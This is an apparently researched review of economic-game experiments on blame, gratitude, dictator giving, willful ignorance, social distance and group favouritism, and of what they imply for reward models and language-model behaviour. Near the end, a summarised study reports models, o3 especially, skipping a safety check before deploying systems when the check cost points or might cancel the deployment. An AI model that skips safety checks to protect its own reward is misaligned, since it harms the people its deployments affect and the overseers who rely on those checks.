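### Blame and gratitude

If intentions matter, people should be more forgiving of an unfair offer when the proposer didn't know it was unfair. John Kagel and colleagues tested this with an ultimatum game over 100 chips, in which each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. An equal split of the money required giving the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal splits much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference. Theo Offerman found that people were 67 percent more likely to reduce another player's payoff when that player had hurt them on purpose than when a computer had made the harmful choice at random.

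An early experiment by Sally Blount only partly fits the theory. Responders accepted lower offers from a random device, as the theory predicts, but not from a neutral third party, who had nothing to gain from a low offer. Fehr and Schmidt suspect that the design explains this result, because some versions misled participants about who had made the offers.

Gratitude is weaker than blame in most of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review. James Cox studied a trust game, in which one player sends money that the experimenter triples, and the other decides how much to return. Players returned about a third more than they gave in a dictator game that started from the same payoffs but involved no earlier act of trust, so most of what looked like gratitude was ordinary giving. Gary Bolton and colleagues found that players gave no extra reward for a kind first move, but Kevin McCabe and colleagues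 found a large effect. In their experiment, two thirds of players responded kindly when the first player chose to make a kind move, compared with one third when the first player was forced to make it.

Charness and Rabin also found little positive reciprocity, but they did find "concern withdrawal", in which people who would normally sacrifice something for a fair outcome stop doing so for a person who wouldn't do the same. A reward that treats kindness as one feature with one weight can't capture this asymmetry. If the developer fits the weight to punishments, the reward will exaggerate people's gratitude, while fitting it to returned favors will understate their anger.

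### Strangers who punish on behalf of strangers

So far the punisher has also been the victim. Fehr and Fischbacher's 2004 experiment, which Fehr and Schmidt summarize, tested whether people would pay to punish unfairness toward someone else. Player A had 100 tokens and could give any number of them to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 tokens and watched. C could then buy punishment points for one token each, and each point took three tokens from A.

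C rarely punished an A who gave 50 or more. When A gave less, about 60 percent of the Cs punished, and they punished more heavily the less A had given. An A who gave nothing lost 42 tokens on average and ended up with 58, still slightly more than from sharing equally. When C was also the recipient in a separate dictator game, the Cs punished every gift below 50 heavily enough to make it unprofitable. When B could punish A directly, B punished more heavily than C did.

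The inequity aversion in the Fehr–Schmidt formula could account for some of this punishment. C had 50 tokens, so any A who was unfair to B, by giving less than 50, also ended up ahead of C. A player C who simply hated being behind would therefore punish in the same cases as one who was enforcing a norm among strangers, which is how many people read the result. Giving C 150 tokens would separate the two motives, because C would then be ahead of A whatever A did.

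*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models in a similar game. One player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points could accept the division or pay a price between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. In the main study, the observers were 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated participants run on four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

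The models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment rate jumped between an even 15:15 split and a slightly uneven 16:14, then stayed high and roughly flat. Price also deterred the models less than it deterred people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more.

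A test of only whether a model rates 16:14 as less fair than 15:15 would miss this difference. A model could pass it and still treat a one-point departure from equality as grossly unfair. Whether a user should report a colleague for a small unfairness to someone else depends mostly on how small the unfairness is and what the user could lose by reporting it.

The comparison needs care because a language model, unlike a person, loses nothing when it pays nine points. The price is only a fact in its prompt. Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate their feelings before deciding, which itself increased punishment. The increase was larger in three of the four models than in people, so the questionnaire probably widened the gap. All four models are also old by now. The two that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price and behaved more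 like people than the other two, so it is risky to assume that current models behave the same way.

### Predicting people over many rounds

The games above end after one or two moves. In longer games, players have a history with each other, so they have more past conduct to reciprocate. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well language models predict people's decisions in such games. They used 10,050 human decisions and 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and an aligned model from the same developer.

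There were four families of games. In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value with each round. In persuasion, a seller who knew a product's quality sent messages to a buyer over 20 rounds. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller proposed prices to each other. The last family consisted of two classic games repeated for ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players choose whether to cooperate, and in the Battle of the Sexes, they choose which of two options to coordinate on.

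Each model received the rules and the full history up to a decision, and Shapira and colleagues recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. They measured how well these probabilities correlated with the people's choices, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. After they excluded pairs with unreliable or uninformative predictions, the base models won 213 comparisons and the aligned models won 22.

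| Game family | All rounds (base–aligned) | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81–13 | not tested | not tested |

In the first round, before the players had any history, the aligned models did better. Their lead is clear only in bargaining, since the other scores, 39 to 33 and 30 to 23, could easily be luck. The aligned models predicted people well on first bargaining offers, which resemble ultimatum offers, but badly as soon as the players had reason to resent each other.

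Further evidence came from 2,416 one-shot games with two options per player, where there was no history and the aligned models won 57 comparisons to the base models' 14. On choices between lotteries, which involve no other player, the aligned models won 62 to 28. Shapira and colleagues attribute these results to alignment pushing a model toward conduct that people approve of, which helps when people behave in approved ways and hurts when they bluff, retaliate or hold grudges. A general loss of ability would have made the aligned models worse in all of these settings.

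The base models' advantage also held in several checks. They won by about five to one when both models in a pair received the same plain text, and again when both received the chat format that only the aligned model had been trained on. Telling the models to play as a selfish, emotional or fair-minded person made little difference. However, the wins are not fully independent evidence, because the 120 pairs come from only 23 model families, and one of these, Qwen, supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons.

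This evidence about reward models is indirect, because Shapira and colleagues tested policies, and a policy can predict people badly even if its reward model is perfect. Suppose a reward model captured the miniature ultimatum games exactly, so that its scores implied 45 percent rejections when (5, 5) was available and 9 percent when (10, 0) was. If it were used to train a policy from a base model evenly split between accepting and rejecting, with β at 3, the policy would reject 35 percent of the time in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second. The policy's predictions would leave out almost everyone who rejects two dollars from a proposer who could have kept everything, although the reward model's scores implied the correct share.

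Here too, "aligned" is a broad term that includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Most of the aligned models went through both this and training on preferences, so the study can't show which stage caused the damage. If it was the imitation, the results have little to do with learned rewards.

The human players' opponents were language models too. In three of the four families, the people saw only a name such as "Alice", and in the fourth they knew they might be facing a machine. They may well have reciprocated as they would with a person. But language models may behave more politely or more consistently than human strangers, so the histories in the data are not quite those that people create together.

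Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, studied a much wider range of behavior using Psych-201, a data set of transcripts from psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They found that training a base model to be a useful assistant made it worse at predicting people in every domain tested. The effect was usually small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Qwen models.

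This seems to conflict with the aligned models' success on one-shot games and lotteries. The studies' different scoring methods may explain this. Binz and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to each individual response, which penalizes a model that is too sure of the most popular answer. Shapira and colleagues used correlations, and in the one-shot games they correlated predictions with the share of people who chose each option. An overconfident model can still do well on that measure if it ranks the games correctly. However, Binz and colleagues checked whether overconfidence alone could explain their result and concluded that it couldn't.

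### Can a reward model learn from the history?

The error calculation for the miniature games assumes a reward that depends only on the final split, but developers don't have to use one. A reward model for a chatbot reads the whole prompt along with the response, so if the user writes that the proposer could have offered five dollars, that is part of the input. The four games are then four different texts, and the model can give "reject" a different score in each.

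This is correct as a point about what a reward model can represent. To reproduce the human rates, the model would have to score "accept" above "reject" by 0.2 points when the alternative was (5, 5), 1.0 when it was (2, 8), 1.5 when there was no alternative and 2.3 when it was (10, 0). Nothing in the structure of a language model prevents it from producing these differences.

Whether the reward model learns to respond to intentions and past conduct depends on the comparisons used to train it. As with the source of the money, the developer needs comparisons of the same two responses under different conditions, such as "accept" and "reject" when the proposer passed up an equal split and when the proposer had no choice.

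The histories also have to vary independently of the offers. Suppose that in the data, the proposers who make low offers are always the ones who have broken a promise. Raters who favor rejection might be reacting to the low offer or to the broken promise, and the reward model could rely entirely on either. It would then misjudge a proposer who kept a promise but made a low offer, or one who broke a promise but made a decent offer.

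Having the history in the prompt isn't enough. Shapira and colleagues' aligned models were given every earlier round, just as the base models were, but predicted people's choices less accurately than the base models from the second round on. The base models' success is encouraging because a reward model may inherit some understanding of grudges and favors from its base model. But training on comparisons that contain few of them does nothing to preserve that understanding.

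Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model further trained on transcripts of human choices in experiments. Unlike the assistants, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average, on tasks that were not in its training data. So further training can make a model better at predicting people if the data are suitable. Centaur learned from records of what people did, whereas a reward model usually learns from what raters prefer to read. A rater may recommend accepting an offer of two dollars that she would angrily refuse herself.

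Researchers can also infer people's intentions from a long series of actions. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round, every member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members, so a contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor more than it returns. After each round, the players see what the others gave on average.

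Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for one reward that explains everything a player does. If a player gives generously for four rounds and nothing afterwards, a single reward that ignores the history might describe them as moderately generous throughout, which is wrong in every round. Hausladen and colleagues instead modelled each player as able to switch between two hidden intentions, one cooperative and one selfish, each with its own reward. Their algorithm estimates both rewards and the probability that a player held each intention in each round.

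The method recovered familiar types, including steady contributors, persistent free riders and people who cooperate at first and then stop for good. It also identified a group that Hausladen and colleagues call Switchers, who made up 21.4 percent of all participants and changed intention in nearly half of all rounds. A model with two hidden intentions predicted unseen data better than a model with one, but its Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, was 75 points worse.

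It isn't clear that the Switchers are reciprocating. Their contributions were only weakly correlated with those of their group (0.14, compared with 0.41 for the other types). A player who changes course about half the time, whatever the others do, is hard to distinguish from one who is guessing. Switchers made up 41 percent of players in games of seven rounds, 10 percent in games of 20 and none in games of 30, which would make sense if many of them were still learning how to play.

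The algorithm is also limited as a model of reciprocity because the probabilities of switching between intentions are fixed. Other players' contributions affect only the rewards within each intention, so the model can show that a player has turned selfish but not that the others provoked her. A reciprocal person turns selfish because others provoked her, and that reason determines whether she would treat the next stranger, who has done nothing to her, any worse.

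## How giving changes with the options, with being observed and with who earned the money

In a dictator game between strangers, the recipient has done nothing to deserve gratitude or anger, so reciprocity can't explain why dictators give. There are three main alternative explanations. Dictators may have a preference for fairness, meaning they care how much the other person ends up with. They may be obeying a norm, a shared rule about what someone in their position ought to do. Or they may want to appear fair, to others or to themselves. All three explanations predict gifts in the standard game, so economists have had to change the game to tell them apart.

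### Letting the dictator take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave students at the University of Maryland $5 each and the dictators another $5, which they could share in 50-cent steps. In two other versions, dictators could also take money from the recipient, exactly $1 in one and any amount up to $5 in the other. A fourth version allowed the same choices as the one with the $5 limit, but both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. The dictator earned $10 and the recipient $5.

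| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take a dollar halved the share of dictators who gave. When dictators could take as much as they could give, the median dictator took $4.50. Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar pattern in an experiment, published in 2008, that let dictators give up to seven units or take up to two.

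A preference for fair outcomes does not easily explain this. If people rank outcomes in a fixed order, adding an option can change their choice only by leading them to pick that option. Some dictators who would have given nothing might now take the dollar, but nobody who would have given a dollar should switch to giving nothing. The share giving nothing should therefore fall or stay the same. List's averages imply that about 10 to 15 of the 46 dictators took the dollar, which leaves between 33 and 43 percent giving nothing, up from 29 percent in the give-only game. With so few players, that rise could be due to chance, but the drop in giving is too big to be due to chance.

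List favors an explanation based on norms. In the standard game, an authority figure gives the dictator some money and asks whether she would like to share it, and giving nothing is the most selfish choice available. Once taking is possible, leaving the recipient's money alone counts as restraint. But the option to take would also suit a dictator who only wants to look decent, because she can now do so without giving anything. List says the experiment can't identify the mechanism.

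Changing a single word also changes behavior. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2023) describes six versions of an all-or-nothing dictator game with identical payoffs and different verbs. When the instructions used the verb "boost", 5 percent of people acted altruistically, compared with 29 percent when the verb was "steal". This is more evidence against a preference that depends on payoffs alone. It doesn't show whether people care about following norms or about how they look, since they can only look bad by the standard of some norm.

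Suppose a developer takes the gifts in List's give-only game at face value and infers a reward from them. Under that reward, if dictators could also take up to $5, the 71 percent who gave would give the same amounts as before and the rest would take the full $5. Recipients would then lose about 13 cents on average. They actually lost an average of $2.48 in the game with that option, so the inferred reward greatly overstates generosity.

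### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber tested whether people would avoid learning how their choices affect someone else. In their basic game, the dictator chooses between A, which pays her $6 and the recipient $1, and B, which pays them $5 each. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 74 percent chose B.

In the other version, a coin flip had decided between this game and one in which the recipient's payoffs were swapped, so that A was better for both players. The dictator knew her own payoffs but not which game she was in, and she could find out for free by clicking a button. Anyone who cares enough about the recipient to give up a dollar should click, so about 74 percent should have done so, but only about half did. In the game where the players' interests conflicted, the share choosing B fell to 37 percent, and everyone who had stayed ignorant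 chose A.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people were just avoiding the extra click or the delay. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the recipient's payoffs and one that didn't, so both choices took the same effort. They also made the experiment double-blind, so even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The result was much the same: 53 percent stayed ignorant, and the share choosing B fell from 78 percent to 22 percent. With only 27 dictators, these percentages are rough.

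Part of the effect may come from inattention rather than from a wish to be selfish without feeling selfish. People who don't look at the recipient's payoffs, even through inattention, have no reason to turn down the extra dollar, so they would choose A. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) tested this by changing whose money was at stake. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5 percent left the charity's payoff hidden. When they divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain themselves, 20.4 percent left a payoff hidden. When one option was simply better and there was no difficult trade-off to avoid, 13.5 percent still didn't look.

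In the version with one charity, 41 percent of the decisions to stay ignorant came from people who avoided information only when their own money was at stake. About 17 percent of participants chose generously when they could see everything and selfishly when they could avoid looking, while 3 percent did the reverse. So concern for appearances explains some of the avoidance, but less than half, and two thirds of participants looked every time. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* reports no such effect when the decision is about a bribe. It suggests that norms against maximizing bribes may be weaker in some settings, which would give people less need for an excuse.

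### When nobody can see

If dictators give to impress the experimenter, they should give less when the experimenter can't identify them. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a dictator game with complete anonymity in 1996, and *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) reports that people still gave in about 40 percent of cases. That is a lower rate than in Engel's meta-analysis, so privacy seems to matter, though this compares different experiments. Larson and Capra found no such drop. With the payoffs visible, their anonymous dictators chose the fair option about as often as the dictators in the original experiment, perhaps because being fair cost them little, as each dollar they gave up gained the recipient four.

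Edward Lazear and colleagues found better evidence that people give reluctantly by letting them pay a small fee to avoid the dictator game. Sharing dropped from 61 percent to 23 percent. A selfish person should play and keep everything, because leaving costs money, and someone who wants the recipient to have the money should play too. Paying to leave makes sense mainly for people who would feel obliged to give if they stayed.

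A reward inferred from observed choices will therefore tend to overstate how generous people are in private. How much depends on what "private" means. Hiding the dictator's identity has an uncertain effect, while giving people a way not to know, or not to be asked, has a large one. A developer's raters usually have neither kind of escape. The prompt presents them with the consequences for the other person, and the developer records their answer. (Knowing that one is training an AI may change behavior in other ways too.)

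This kind of error might be welcome. If a user is selling a car and asks whether to have the brakes checked first, most people would want the advice to be fairer to the buyer than an anonymous seller would be. But a reward model's scores would then poorly predict what the seller on the other side of a deal will do.

### Money that someone has earned

In most dictator games the money is a windfall. Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn it by answering quiz questions. These dictators gave less than those in earlier studies, and when they were completely anonymous, 95 percent kept everything, which is the prediction for selfish players. Hoffman's dictators were just as anonymous but had received a windfall, and about 40 percent shared. Concern about what other people might think can't explain this difference, because nobody could identify the dictators in either experiment.

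A preference for equal payoffs doesn't explain it either, because a dollar is worth the same whether or not someone earned it. A norm that people may keep what they have earned does explain it, and List's mail-sorting version tests this further. The average amount taken from recipients fell from $2.48 to $1.00, when it should have risen if earning money only made dictators greedier. Only 13 of the 47 dictators took anything, and 66 percent neither gave nor took. Respect for ownership predicts both changes, since the recipients had earned their money too. It also fits the students who demanded their own five dollars back in the ultimatum game that Jolls and colleagues ran.

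One could reasonably call this respect for ownership a preference for fairness, if fairness includes what people deserve. But the utility function would then need a term for where the money came from, which the Fehr–Schmidt formula lacks.

A reward inferred from how people divide windfalls would therefore overstate how much they are willing to give from their own earnings and how much they are willing to take from someone else's. For example, a user might ask whether to split $500 with a flatmate. Splitting it is an obvious suggestion if the money came from a raffle ticket they found in the hall, but an odd one if it is the user's overtime pay. If it is the flatmate's overtime pay, the user has no right to divide it.

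### Inferring a reward from the wrong set of options

The taking games also expose a problem with inferring rewards from behavior. What a choice reveals about someone depends on their other options, and an observer may be wrong about those options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, call this error choice-set misspecification. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps the shopper from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

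Their observer assumes that people choose option c from a set C with probability

P(c | C) = exp(r(c)) / Σ exp(r(c′))

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. (This leaves out a parameter for how reliably people choose the better option.) With two options, it is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a man can give a stranger $1 or nothing, and gives nothing. Beforehand, an observer considers two rewards equally likely. The generous one adds a point for each dollar the stranger gains, and the selfish one subtracts a point. The table shows what the observer concludes under different assumptions about the man's options.

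| Options the observer assumes | Chance of giving nothing if selfish | Chance of giving nothing if generous | Observer's probability that he is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $1, or nothing | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Give $1, nothing, or take $1 | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| Nothing, or take $1 | 27% | 73% | 27% |

The top row is correct. In the bottom row, the observer thinks the man could have taken a dollar and held back, so she mistakes his selfishness for restraint. The reverse also happens. If an observer doesn't know that a cashier could easily shortchange tourists, a cashier who never does so looks like someone who gives strangers nothing.

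The bottom row shows the kind of error that Freedman and colleagues found most harmful. The man and the observer's model of him each have an option that the other lacks, and the option he would have liked best, taking the dollar, exists only in the model. In their simulations of a robot learning to cross a grid containing lava, this kind of error reduced the reward by an average of 2.06 points, compared with 0.23 and roughly zero for the two most similar kinds. Some errors did no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues suggest that an observer is safer assuming too many options than too few. In the example, following this advice would move her from the bottom row to the middle one, where she learns nothing instead of something false.

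Comparisons between chatbot responses largely avoid this problem, because the developer knows which two responses the rater saw. It is more serious for inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer sees only what people did.

Even an observer who knows all the options can infer the wrong reward, because the formula assumes that r(c) doesn't depend on what else is in C, and the choices of List's dictators suggest that it does. The direction of the error depends on the form of the reward. Suppose the reward falls by a fixed amount for every dollar given, and the formula's randomness accounts for the gifts. Fitted to the average gift of $1.33 in the give-only game, this reward predicts that dictators who can take up to $5 will take about $3.40 on average. They actually took $2.48, so the inferred reward understates their generosity. The prediction that give-only choices overstate generosity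 therefore holds when the model attributes gifts to real concern for the recipient, but not when it attributes them to mistakes.

### Language models given the same instructions

Researchers have given many of these games to language models. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including small versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with ten neutral wordings of the dictator game. They repeated each wording ten times and varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). Most models usually gave half, which is more than people give on average. When the models departed from an equal split, they tended to give more than half, although Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others did.

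People approve most of an equal split, even if they don't choose one themselves. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) had participants rate every possible division of ten units and found that approval peaked at five, whether the dictator was a person or a language model.

Some models also responded to details that shouldn't matter. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and that it became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. Copying DeepSeek's long system prompt into other models made several of them more generous. The study did not vary whether dictators could take money, who was watching or who had earned the money, so it doesn't show whether these conditions affect models' giving as they affect people's.

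The role a prompt assigns can affect giving more than the payoffs do. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, asked open-weight models either to play the dictator or to advise the person playing. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1 percent as an adviser. It gave 16 percent when the prompt addressed it as a player, and 44 percent when the prompt described the game from outside and then assigned it the dictator's role. Chatbots mostly advise, so a test in which they play may be a poor guide to their advice. Disguising the decision as a currency exchange also made the models more self-interested.

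Some of the apparent fairness may come from imperfect recall of economics research. Phi 4 justified offering 40 percent in a dictator game on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. That is a good reason in an ultimatum game, but the recipient in a dictator game cannot reject the offer.

In the closest comparison with the taking experiments, Capraro and colleagues had GPT-4 predict choices rather than make them. They gave it the instructions from 108 dictator games played in 12 countries and asked how 1,000 people would behave in each.

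| Game | What people did | What GPT-4 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game, average share given | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Game with an option to take, average share given | −16.7% | 17.6% |
| All-or-nothing game with "boost", altruistic choices | 5% | 36.8% |
| All-or-nothing game with "steal", altruistic choices | 29% | 55% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that the option to take would reduce giving, but its predictions fell by about 25 percentage points, while the human averages differ by 47. It predicted that people would give on balance in games where they actually took. A reward learned mostly from give-only choices would be expected to produce this error, but the study can't show that preference training caused it. GPT-4 may have learned to overestimate people's generosity from its original training text. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing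 large language models' ability to predict*, found that GPT-4o also overestimated altruism.

More recent models behave differently from people when they can avoid information. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether to deploy systems in areas such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful deployment earned 100 points, and the models could check for evidence of a safety problem before deciding. When checking was free and created no further duties, all four models checked every time, whereas only about half of the dictators looked at the recipient's payoffs.

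Charging 60 points for the check reduced the checking rate to 72 percent for Opus, 33 percent for GPT-5.5, 32 percent for Sonnet and 18 percent for o3. To test whether the models were avoiding unwelcome knowledge, Tafveez made the check free again but added a duty to fix any problem it revealed, with a possible delay or cancellation. o3's rate fell to 40 percent, then recovered to 86 percent when the duty remained without the threat of cancellation. So o3 was mostly protecting its points, not avoiding the duty. GPT-5.5 and Opus still checked every time.

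The comparison with people is rough, because checking safety before a launch is a much more obvious duty than looking up a stranger's payoff in a game. A closer test would give a model the $6 and $5 options with the recipient's payoffs hidden and ask it to advise a user who would rather not look.

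## How fairness varies between friends, strangers, groups and societies

The players in most of these games knew nothing about each other. Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about the person they are dealing with, and that knowledge affects how much they give. Psychologists use the term social distance for how close one person feels to another. It is smallest between partners or best friends and largest between strangers.

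### From a close friend to a near-stranger

Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured how fast generosity falls as social distance grows. They asked people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the dearest at number 1 and a mere acquaintance at number 100. Each participant then said how much money he or she would forgo so that a particular person on the list could have $75. The amounts followed a hyperbola:

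v = V / (1 + kN)

Here v is what the participant would give up, V is the undiscounted value of the reward, N is the other person's place on the list, and k sets how steeply concern falls as N rises. The fitted k was about 0.05. With V at $75, a participant would give up 75/1.25, or $60, for a close friend in fifth place, and 75/6, or $12.50, for an acquaintance in hundredth place.

People differ a good deal in k. In the version of the task in *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, someone who values $40 for herself and $55 for person 25 equally has a k of 0.015. She would give up $30 for person 100.

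Jones and Rachlin also tried an exponential curve, on which each step down the list removes the same percentage of the value. According to *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, the hyperbola fitted their data better, but the two curves are hard to tell apart among close friends. The exponential below loses a third of its value every ten places, so it meets the hyperbola at number 10.

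| Place on the list | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.43 | $72.02 |
| 5 | $60.00 | $61.24 |
| 10 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 50 | $21.43 | $9.88 |
| 100 | $12.50 | $1.30 |

Over the first ten places, the curves differ by less than $1.30, which the noise in real choices would easily hide. At number 100, one is almost ten times the other. If a developer's data covered only family and close friends, both curves would fit, and advice about distant acquaintances would depend on which one the learning algorithm happened to produce. The list includes only people the participant knows, so it isn't obvious what N should be for a stranger.

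The money in this task is usually imaginary, but experiments with real money have found a similar pattern. In a study published in 2009, Stephen Leider and colleagues mapped the friendships of Harvard students and ran online giving experiments with them. The students gave friends 52 percent more than they gave randomly chosen strangers. The prospect of future dealings added another 24 percent when a gift increased the total payoff. Jacob Goeree and colleagues ran dictator games in a girls' school and found that gifts were roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of friendship links between the two girls, so a friend of a friend would get about half as much as a friend.

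Leider's 24 percent comes from weak reciprocity, since a friend can return a favor, while the 52 percent remains when she can't. Someone who observed only ordinary gifts between friends would see both effects combined with whatever the giver would have given anyone, and couldn't tell which part a stranger would get.

The discount curve also depends on the kind of outcome. People value a stranger's money less than their own, but *Social discounting of pain* reports that participants accept pain to spare an anonymous person they will never meet again, and even pay more to relieve that person's pain than similar pain of their own. A reward model fitted to advice about money would therefore undervalue strangers if a developer used it to score advice about injuries.

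### Language models and closeness

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether 22 language models judge a scenario differently when the person in need is a relative instead of a stranger. The scenarios set a moral rule against that person's need. For example, a law-abiding citizen who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for his child. They also compared the models with 132 people on 20 of the scenarios.

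Changing the relationship made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action, a bigger shift than when the text spelled out the good consequences (8 points) or emphasized the victim's suffering (10.5 points). Most models shifted most in response to the consequences. GPT-4o mini matched people's judgments on 65 percent of the original scenarios, but its shifts for relatives correlated only weakly with theirs, at 0.28. Llama 3.1 70B matched on only 45 percent but had a higher correlation, 0.43. With so few scenarios, these correlations are noisy, and the order of the models could easily change. Even so, a developer who checks a model only on the cases about strangers can't assume that it also gets the effect of closeness right.

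*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, fraud or burglary by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. When asked whether reporting the crime is right, every model had a median reporting rate above 90 percent. When asked whether people do report such crimes, the models gave much lower rates, which fell as the relationship grew closer. When asked "Do you report it", they gave answers close to their moral judgments.

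So these models can account for family loyalty, at least in their predictions, but mostly leave it out of their own decisions. This fits Shapira and colleagues' explanation for their aligned models' errors, which is that alignment pushes a model toward conduct people approve of. A mismatch with human behavior can also favor strangers. For example, a victim with no tie to the witness does better if the witness reports her own brother, though the witness may not want that advice.

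### Favoring one's own group

People can favor strangers who belong to their own group, even when the group is based on something trivial. In a 1971 study, Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys that they had been put into one of two groups on grounds such as a preference for one of two painters. Each boy then divided money between two others whom he knew only by code number and group. The boys favored their own group, although no boy could give money to himself.

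In that respect the boys were spectators, who judge a division without having a stake in it. Dictators and ultimatum players are stakeholders, because whatever they give comes out of their own share. Daniel Balliet and colleagues pooled 212 results in 2014, mostly from stakeholders, and found that people cooperate more with their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. The difference was 0.19 in games such as the dictator game and 0.42 in games where each player's payoff depends on what the others do. If gifts followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.19 would make a gift to an insider larger than a gift to an outsider about 55 percent of the time.

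People may treat insiders better than outsiders because they are especially kind to insiders or because they are hostile to outsiders. Balliet and colleagues concluded that the gap came mostly from extra kindness. In a 2008 study by Nir Halevy and colleagues, each player could keep money, pay it into a pool that helped the player's own group, or pay it into a pool that helped the group equally and also hurt the other group. Players used the harmless pool almost exclusively. But many of the boys Tajfel studied accepted less money for their own group in order to widen its lead over the other.

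Group membership also changes the weights in the Charness–Rabin formula. In 2009 Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li sorted participants into groups by their taste in paintings and estimated the weights people put on the payoffs of insiders and outsiders. When the chooser was ahead, the weight (ρ) was about 0.47 for insiders and 0.32 for outsiders. When the chooser was behind, the weight (σ) was almost zero for insiders and about −0.11 for outsiders. An observer who watched people deal only with their own group would therefore see almost no envy and have little reason to predict it toward outsiders.

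Real groups can produce larger gaps in giving than groups based on taste in painters. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses two American dictator-game studies as benchmarks. In Iyengar and Westwood's 2015 study, Democrats gave fellow Democrats 66 cents more than they gave Republicans, and Republicans favored their own side by 65 cents. In a 2019 study by Whitt and colleagues, the gaps were $2.46 and $2.33. Whitt and colleagues suspected that growing partisanship explained the increase, though the instructions and participants also differed. Whatever the cause, a reward fitted to the earlier study would have greatly underpredicted the gaps in the later one. We can't tell from these gaps how much is affection for one's own party and how much is dislike of the other.

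Moon and colleagues then simulated the players with base models. When the prompt gave Qwen 2.5 only a list of demographic answers, the gap in the earlier study was $1.66 for simulated Democrats and 26 cents for simulated Republicans. When the prompt contained a long life story for each player, the gaps were 72 and 73 cents, close to the human ones. A base model evidently contains much information about how people treat rivals, but a short description of the person may not elicit it.

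### Groups of language-model agents

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran a version of Tajfel's experiment on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. An agent with an arbitrary group label divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. When the agent could keep nothing, twelve of the OpenAI models strongly favored their own group, with a median gap of about six points. When it could keep points for itself, the gap fell to about two points.

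The usual test, in which generosity requires no sacrifice, therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of a label. A language model loses nothing real by keeping points either, but having that option ended nearly all the lopsided splits.

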